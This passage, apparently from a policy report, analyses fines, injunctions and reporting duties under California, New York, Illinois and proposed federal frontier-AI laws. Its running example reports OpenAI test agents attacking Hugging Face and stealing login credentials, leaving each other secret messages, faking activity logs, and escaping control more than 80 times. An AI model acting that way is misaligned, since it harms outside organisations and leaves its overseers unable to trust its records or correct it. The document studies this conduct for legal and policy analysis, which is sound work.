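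The attack involved about 700 agents, meaning copies of the models acting on their own, and more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a named model in OpenAI's main series, and at least one other had not been released.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

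A state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

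KQED reads the exception for evaluations as covering the whole test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke the models into deceiving the company or attacking a real business. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes.

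They also doubted whether the models had deceived OpenAI, since public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the state official had answered the legislators, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case for treating the attack as a reportable incident, but the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

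Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement. The bill treated an event as a reportable incident if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, or if important controls failed, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The event did not have to involve deception or injury.

A fine is less certain. SB 1047 exempted training and reasonable evaluation from its release rules, so the state would have had to rely on the duties that applied from the start, such as taking reasonable care to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to show theft, damage or an imminent threat to the public, and the stolen login credentials might have been enough. The maximum fine for a first violation would then have exceeded $10 million if the model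 had cost more than $100 million to train.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of new models during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that they might be necessary.

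Newsom's office responded to criticism by pointing out that SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the law's update procedure is narrow. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It is not required to advise on the definition of an incident or the size of the fine.

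### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The most detailed account of the complaint, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

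The case covers more than the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

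OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their own systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. But if every lab had identified the problem before July, that would support Bonta's allegation that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

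Neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press reports a claim under SB 53. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), which quotes from the 31-page filing, does not mention one either. The filing may cite SB 53 to support the unfair competition claim, since the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices. In the statements these outlets quote, Bonta does not explain why the state sued under the laws it did.

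The limits of SB 53 are a likely explanation. The law contains no general duty to test models securely or to keep them from attacking others. The state's emergency office had said that the attack was not reportable, which would have weakened any claim that OpenAI broke the law by failing to report it. Bonta could have argued that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, but he would have had to find a specific promise it had broken.

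SB 53's ban on misleading statements comes closer to what the state alleges. However, it mainly covers statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a large developer's statements about following its framework. Unfair competition law isn't limited to these subjects, so the state can also rely on ordinary assurances about careful testing. SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in force, so Bonta could use them.

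Other states have also looked to consumer law. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. They said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and demanded that it stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

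### How many violations

In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows others to be added. At that rate, one $1 million fine under SB 53 equals the penalties for 400 violations by one defendant, or for 200 violations if both defendants pay for each. The table applies the rate to different ways of counting violations, using an invented figure of one million misled customers.

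| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for both companies |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each customer misled about safety | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The law and the sum per violation are the same in every row, but the highest total is 12,500 times the lowest. Counting each automated action as a violation seems a stretch, because the law is about business practices and a single command from an agent is hardly a practice. Counting each misled customer fits the claim about false assurances better, but the state would have to show that those customers had received the assurances. A judge could also count violations much more narrowly, and the total might then be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

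The same question of how to count violations would arise under SB 53. OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million if Bonta had proved one failure to follow a framework, but up to $80 million if a judge had treated each of the 80 incidents as a separate failure. Counting would have mattered in another way under SB 1047, because the maximum for any violation after the first was three times as high.

### Orders and profits

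In the suit, California also seeks remedies that SB 53 does not provide. Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine, so a developer that pays could keep the same testing practices until the state brings another case. Unfair competition and nuisance law allow injunctions, as SB 1047 would have. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

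Such an order could cost far more than the fine. OpenAI has said that tightening security for training and testing took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until stronger controls were ready. A delay of a few months might matter more to a developer racing its competitors than a fine of several million dollars.

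OpenAI has already made some of these changes voluntarily, so complying with an order would cost it less. But it could reverse a voluntary change if the safeguards became too expensive or a competitor moved ahead. Under an injunction, it would need the court's permission to do so, and it could be punished for disobeying even if nothing went wrong. How much an injunction adds would depend on its wording. A judge can easily check whether a monitoring system exists, but an order to keep testing "secure" would bring back the expert disputes that SB 53 was meant to avoid.

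The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. In principle this could be the largest sum in the case, but it is difficult to link any profit to the conduct. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, partly with a model that OpenAI was not selling, so the test itself brought in no revenue. The state might have more success with the misleading statements, if it can show that customers paid for OpenAI's products because they believed those statements.

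The nuisance claim has a similar difficulty, because the state must show an effect on a considerable number of people and the attack hit one company. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users generally, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of the tests. No court has ruled on either claim.

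## New York and Illinois: fixed fines, later duties and a proposal for daily fines

New York and Illinois took California's SB 53 as their model, and both set the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. New York's legislature had passed a bill with fines of up to $30 million, but the bill was rewritten with the lower maximums. One of its sponsors now wants fines up to those lower maximums to be charged daily.

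### The bill New York's legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let the attorney general seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one. Unlike the main fine in California's SB 1047, these fines did not depend on harm or an imminent threat, so a developer that only failed to publish its safety plan would have faced the same maximum as one that caused harm.

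Unlike SB 53, the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model but not training or testing, so the ban would not have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill's reporting duty might have applied, because it defined an incident much as SB 1047 did.

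The bill covered large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that this would cover developers with no revenue, and gave Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as a likely example. The bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The threshold for those was $5 million in computing costs.

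According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign* page called the fines "steep" and warned of a chilling effect on jobs and investment. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk.

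That last objection is only partly right. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, and so mostly had discretion over whom to sue. But before each release, a developer would still have had to guess what a judge might later call unreasonable, with at least $10 million at stake.

### What Governor Hochul changed

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, these "chapter amendments" range from technical corrections to changes that significantly weaken the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act under such an agreement on 19 December 2025. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier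 AI Developers* (2026).

The law Governor Hochul signed differed from the one she announced. Her press release, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gave the maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million and promised a new oversight office. The statute still had fines of $10 million and $30 million and a threshold based on computing costs, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted at the time.

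Legislators passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original text was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so on a literal reading the $30 million maximum was in force for eight days. The amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California.

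| Provision | Text passed in June 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers who can be fined | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |
| Releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Injunctions | Available for any breach of the safety duties | None in the Act |
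| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of computing | No separate rule |
| Scale of harm that counts as a catastrophe | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Power to write further rules | None | Given to a new state office |

The table omits outside audits because neither text requires them. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough to qualify, but the law contains no such duty. The text legislators passed in June 2025 had no audit duty either, so the deal with Hochul did not remove one.

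For the largest developers, the removal of the release ban probably mattered more than the lower fine. A company with billions in revenue could pay $10 million almost as easily as $1 million. The ban would have given the attorney general grounds to seek an injunction, which could have kept a new model off the market.

The new threshold also created the same gap as in California. A frontier developer without revenue must still publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it under the Act for failing to do so. However, the amended law covers a company with high revenue even if computing becomes so cheap that its model costs less than $100 million to train.

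New York's definition of a critical safety incident now matches California's almost word for word. The California official who concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable would probably have reached the same conclusion under New York's law. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The higher maximum for later violations also makes New York's fines larger than California's when breaches repeat. Suppose a large developer fails to send the state four quarterly risk summaries. If each missing summary is one violation, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three). The New York Act does not define "subsequent", so the developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has ruled on an earlier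 one. That reading would reduce the New York maximum to $4 million.

### DIGIT and the preparations for January 2027

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, except that DIGIT accepts the statement without assessing whether the model is safe. The statement lists the developer's addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact, and the developer must renew it every two years or when something important changes. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone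 who did in the previous five years.

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT, after a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information. But a spokesperson would not explain how the state would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general could perhaps seek a further $1 million by arguing that the disclosure statement is one of the documents the Act requires developers to submit.

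Large developers also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the department divides among them "in pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify whether the shares are based on revenue, computing or something else. A developer that doesn't pay on time can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid amount.

Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, unless the two agree on another schedule. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report on the incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether officials are overlooking breaches.

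DIGIT may also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. The fine applies to any document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", so it would probably cover documents that DIGIT requires later. DIGIT could require reports on events like the Hugging Face attack, although a developer might argue that the Legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition of an incident. Unlike Canada's AIDA, New York's law does not depend on regulations for its main duties, so the attorney general can enforce them from January even if DIGIT has written no rules.

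The state is also adding technical staff. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers at Binghamton University will test AI systems independently. The centre will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. These reviews could show that a framework is vague, but the Act does not let DIGIT reject one for being too weak.

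Only the attorney general can seek fines under the Act, except for the penalties for failing to register or pay. On 17 November 2026, the day after California sued OpenAI, that office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Act requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, so the new unit may see evidence that the public does not. It will still have to pay staff and legal costs for cases worth $1 million to $3 million per violation, against companies that can afford to defend them.

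### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* dates the signing to 7 July. The law has the same maximum fines as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An amendment made clear that private citizens cannot sue under it.

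Illinois places mostly familiar duties on large developers. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As in New York, they must also file disclosure statements and pay proportional fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law strengthens internal reporting for whistleblowers and bars local governments from regulating AI.

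The main new duty in the Illinois bill is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

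The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. TechNet's objection is therefore fair when a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor has to decide what was appropriate. The objection is weaker when the promises are specific.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists disclosure statements and incident reports among the duties that start on that date. Legislators delayed audits and some other duties by a year, to 1 January 2028. These dates matter less for the duties that Illinois shares with California and New York, because large developers already face fines for similar breaches in California and will soon face them in New York. Because of the delay to audits, no developer in the United States can breach a state audit duty for frontier models before 2028.

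### What the companies' support suggests

The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0. CBS News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout. But OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

The simplest explanation is that the law placed little extra burden on them. Both companies already had to comply with California's law and were preparing for New York's, so Illinois mainly added an audit, a fee and another set of filings. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as industry best practice. A maximum fine of $3 million per violation is also a small risk for companies of this size.

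The companies may also have preferred a common standard to a different law in every state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice, according to WTOP News. Legislators had also amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information.

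A law that industry supports can still be useful. It makes voluntary practices harder to abandon, and careful developers benefit if less careful rivals have to bear the same costs. But the contrast with New York suggests that industry support may depend on how strict a bill is. Industry groups there campaigned against a bill with a release ban and fines ten times as high as those in the Illinois bill. The two leading developers endorsed the Illinois bill, which has no release ban. The comparison is limited because the same organisations did not take part in both disputes.

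### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, two months before the original law was due to start, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stricter bill, S10731, called the RAISE Act 2.0. It would fine companies up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

The table compares one continuous breach under all three New York texts. It treats the whole breach as a single violation under the first two, which have no daily fine for breaches of the safety duties.

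| Length of breach | June 2025 text (first / later violation) | Current law (first / later violation) | RAISE Act 2.0 (first / later violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| 10 days | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| 30 days | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $30 million / $90 million |
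| 90 days | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $90 million / $270 million |

A breach lasting eleven days or more would bring a larger fine than under the penalties that Hochul negotiated away. The fine for a false statement would depend largely on whether each day it stays uncorrected counts as another day of violation.

The bill would also return to using spending to decide which companies are covered. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whether or not they have revenue. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes this as a way to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. The threshold is ten times the one in the 2025 bill, but it counts development spending generally, while the earlier one counted only the cost of computing for training.

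Many of the new duties concern AI systems that help to build other AI systems. Developers would assess risks every 90 days, report every quarter on how much of their research is automated, and notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in automation or risk. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* also lists annual outside audits and a senior officer's certification of filings. Certification gives the officer a strong reason to check a filing before it goes to the state, and could make it harder for the company to argue later that a false statement was an honest mistake.

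DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. A limit on computing might cost a developer more than the daily fine. But developers do much of their training in other states and would probably challenge New York's authority to restrict it there.

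Gounardes argues that the public "can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents in which models did things they were not supposed to do. Snyder supports examiners by citing the Hugging Face investigation, in which outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to company information. Without examiners, the state depends largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who risk their careers to raise concerns.

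Gounardes had introduced narrower bills in May 2026. S10373 dealt with third-party checks on whether developers comply with the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). S10456 would have required the state to set minimum standards for safety frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). Together with the new bill, they would restore much of the outside control over developers that legislators gave up in 2025.

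TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements in earlier bills would carry more weight here if an examiner's view could lead to fines of $1 million a day, though a state licence would partly answer its complaint about missing certification. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, appeared shortly before the new bill. Bailey defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument works well against fixed technical limits in a statute, but it is weaker against examiners and a regulator, who can change what they look for as models change.

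Legislators might also reasonably want to see how the existing law works before they replace it. No company has had to comply with it yet, so nobody knows whether $1 million is too little. But some gaps are already visible, such as the lack of a fine for developers without revenue and the narrow definition of an incident.

In early November the bill was before the Senate Rules Committee. It belongs to the 2025–2026 legislative session, so if it does not pass by the end of December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. They would then need the signature of Governor Hochul, who insisted on lower fines in 2025. She has since said the state will look for more ways to strengthen its AI safety laws in the coming months.

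## Bills in the US Congress: daily fines and the fate of state laws

The FRONTIER Act, which two House members proposed in July 2026, would have overridden the main safety duties that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, but raised the maximum fine from California's $1 million per violation to $1 million per violation per day. Congress has not passed that bill or any other on frontier AI. By early December three newer proposals had appeared, none of which would override stricter state laws.

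### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months that the developers were following it. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day.

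The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, contains only the rules for frontier models. The sponsors kept the daily fine, cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and gave the Commerce Secretary power to stop a model in an emergency. They also removed the June draft's expiry date, which would have ended its duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. But only the very largest developers would now need a licensed assessor.

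Both versions define a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the June definition did not require actual harm. The July definition includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even without harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which a California official found not reportable under SB 53. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

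### Three tiers of developer

In the text before the US House of Representatives, each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include those of affiliates.

| Tier | Coverage threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
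| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed assessor; respond to its recommendations; publish a redacted copy of its reports |

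The sponsors added spending as a criterion because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models might be. In the June draft, even the lowest tier covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without being covered.

The next table shows how the change would affect four hypothetical developers, each with a frontier model and steady revenue. It assumes that the June draft measured the $50 million over one year, as it did the $500 million.

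| Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | No duties | Lowest tier |
| $20 million | $2 billion | No duties | Large |
| $1 billion | $800 million | Large | Lowest tier |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |

The start-up without revenue has duties in July only because the sponsors removed the revenue requirement from the lowest tier. A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to count as large, so a company with no sales could spend $50 billion without having to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The RAISE Act 2.0 in New York would close this gap by counting spending alone.

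Adding a spending test let the sponsors set a much lower revenue threshold for large developers, so the second company is covered. The third is no longer covered because it trained its model cheaply, despite its high revenue. If training gets cheaper, more companies could be exempt for the same reason.

The bill counts money spent on AI whether a company books it as an expense or an investment, so developers could not avoid the threshold through accounting choices. The definition of an affiliate is weaker, because it covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count. This is probably a drafting error, but a developer just below a threshold would have good reason to rely on it.

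### What the daily fines cover

The $1 million daily maximum applies to every duty in the two lower tiers, so a large developer that published its safety framework 90 days late could be fined up to $90 million. The federal Attorney General could also ask for an injunction.

The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. But the registration duty is in the same section as the other duties, and the $1 million maximum covers any violation of that section. The government could argue that the $1 million maximum applies to failing to register too, and a developer would reply that the specific penalty overrides the general one.

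The fines for the top tier have larger gaps. The licensed assessor must report at least every six months on whether a developer is managing catastrophic risk well enough. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor has seven more days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Commerce Department a report that includes this opinion.

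This procedure does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It could reply on time that it intends to do nothing, pass on the assessor's objection, and owe no fine, unless it misrepresented its plans or its own framework committed it to following the recommendations. The Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory, but the list of breaches that carry a fine does not mention such rules.

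That list also leaves out the duties to keep records for five years and to show officials the unredacted assessment on request. It does include a subsection that no developer could violate, because it only lets state attorneys general receive reports. The record-keeping duty comes next in the text, so the sponsors may have meant to list that instead. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, but not a fine, for violations of the omitted duties.

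Assessors would face no fine for a false report. They would lose their licence, and anyone suing them over a catastrophe would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection may attract firms to a new and risky line of work, but the risk of losing their licence would be almost the only check on careless assessors.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

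A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can apply for a hearing within the first ten days. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application and must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the risk is imminent.

Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days would risk $450 million in fines before a judge had considered whether the order was justified. When the government sues to collect a fine for defying a final order, the developer cannot argue that the order was invalid. It must challenge the order separately and obey it in the meantime, unless a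 court suspends it.

The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps to defy it, such as a cloud company that keeps the model running. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not avoid the order by retraining and renaming the model.

Wilfully defying an emergency order is a crime, with up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Under the criminal clause, each day isn't a separate violation, so a company might owe far less after a conviction than in a civil case. The prison term is aimed at executives, because the clause also covers anyone who wilfully directs a violation. State attorneys general, who could sue over the ordinary duties, have no role in enforcing emergency orders.

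### Which fines would survive late rules

The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- the licensing and oversight of assessors
- criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

Within the same period, the Under Secretary must also set up systems for receiving incident reports and risk summaries. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a delay may limit which fines the government could impose.

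| Duty | When it begins | If the Under Secretary is late |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying an emergency order | On enactment | Fines still possible |
| Reports on new models | On enactment | Fines still possible, except in disputes over modified models |
| Telling law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that puts lives at imminent risk | On enactment | Fines still possible |
| Reporting other incidents to the Commerce Department | When the reporting system opens | Fines unlikely, because developers must use that system |
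| Safety framework and yearly audit | After one year | Fines possible for missing a topic the bill lists |
| Registration | After one year | Fines unlikely without an official form |
| Licensed assessor | Up to a year after the first suitable licence | No fines |

The highest fine and several of the $1 million fines would therefore exist from the start, unlike the fines for breaching safety duties in Canada's AIDA. The assessor requirement is the most vulnerable to delay, because the licensing standard is demanding and the profession barely exists. Before licensing an assessor, the Under Secretary must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk levels.

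State enforcement could also stall. State attorneys general can sue only after opting in to receive reports under the Under Secretary's regulations. The bill says the Under Secretary "may" write the opt-in procedure, but it sets no deadline. An administration that wanted to keep states out of enforcement might not write it.

### Missing investigators and missing money

Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that the Under Secretary could receive reports of incidents but not investigate them. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena documents, question employees or inspect a laboratory. In aviation, by contrast, a separate US board with subpoena power investigates crashes. Unless the Under Secretary requires more, an incident report needs to contain little beyond the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

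The gap matters less for very large developers, whose assessors can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and may refer violations to the Attorney General. A large developer's yearly auditor has similar access and must describe any material departure from the framework. Developers in the lowest tier have neither an assessor nor an auditor, so if a start-up failed to report an incident, officials would probably learn of it only from a victim, a journalist or an employee.

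The FRONTIER Act would not protect employees who become whistleblowers. The June draft included such protections, but the sponsors left them out.

The bill also provides no money. Its fees could be used only to cover the cost of running the register. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Congress could fund the new office separately. If it didn't, the rules and the fines that depend on them would be more likely to come late. The office would also have little independence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term.

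Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Other groups were more supportive. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argued in a statement republished by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But developers choose and pay their assessors, so competition could also reward lenient ones. The bill's main safeguard against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

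### Trahan's revised version

Trahan reworked the bill in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not joined the new bill, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

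Neither account mentions a change to the fines. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. As in the July version, a developer could be fined for hiding a risk or breaking its own promises, but the government would set no standard for how safe a model must be.

### The other federal proposals

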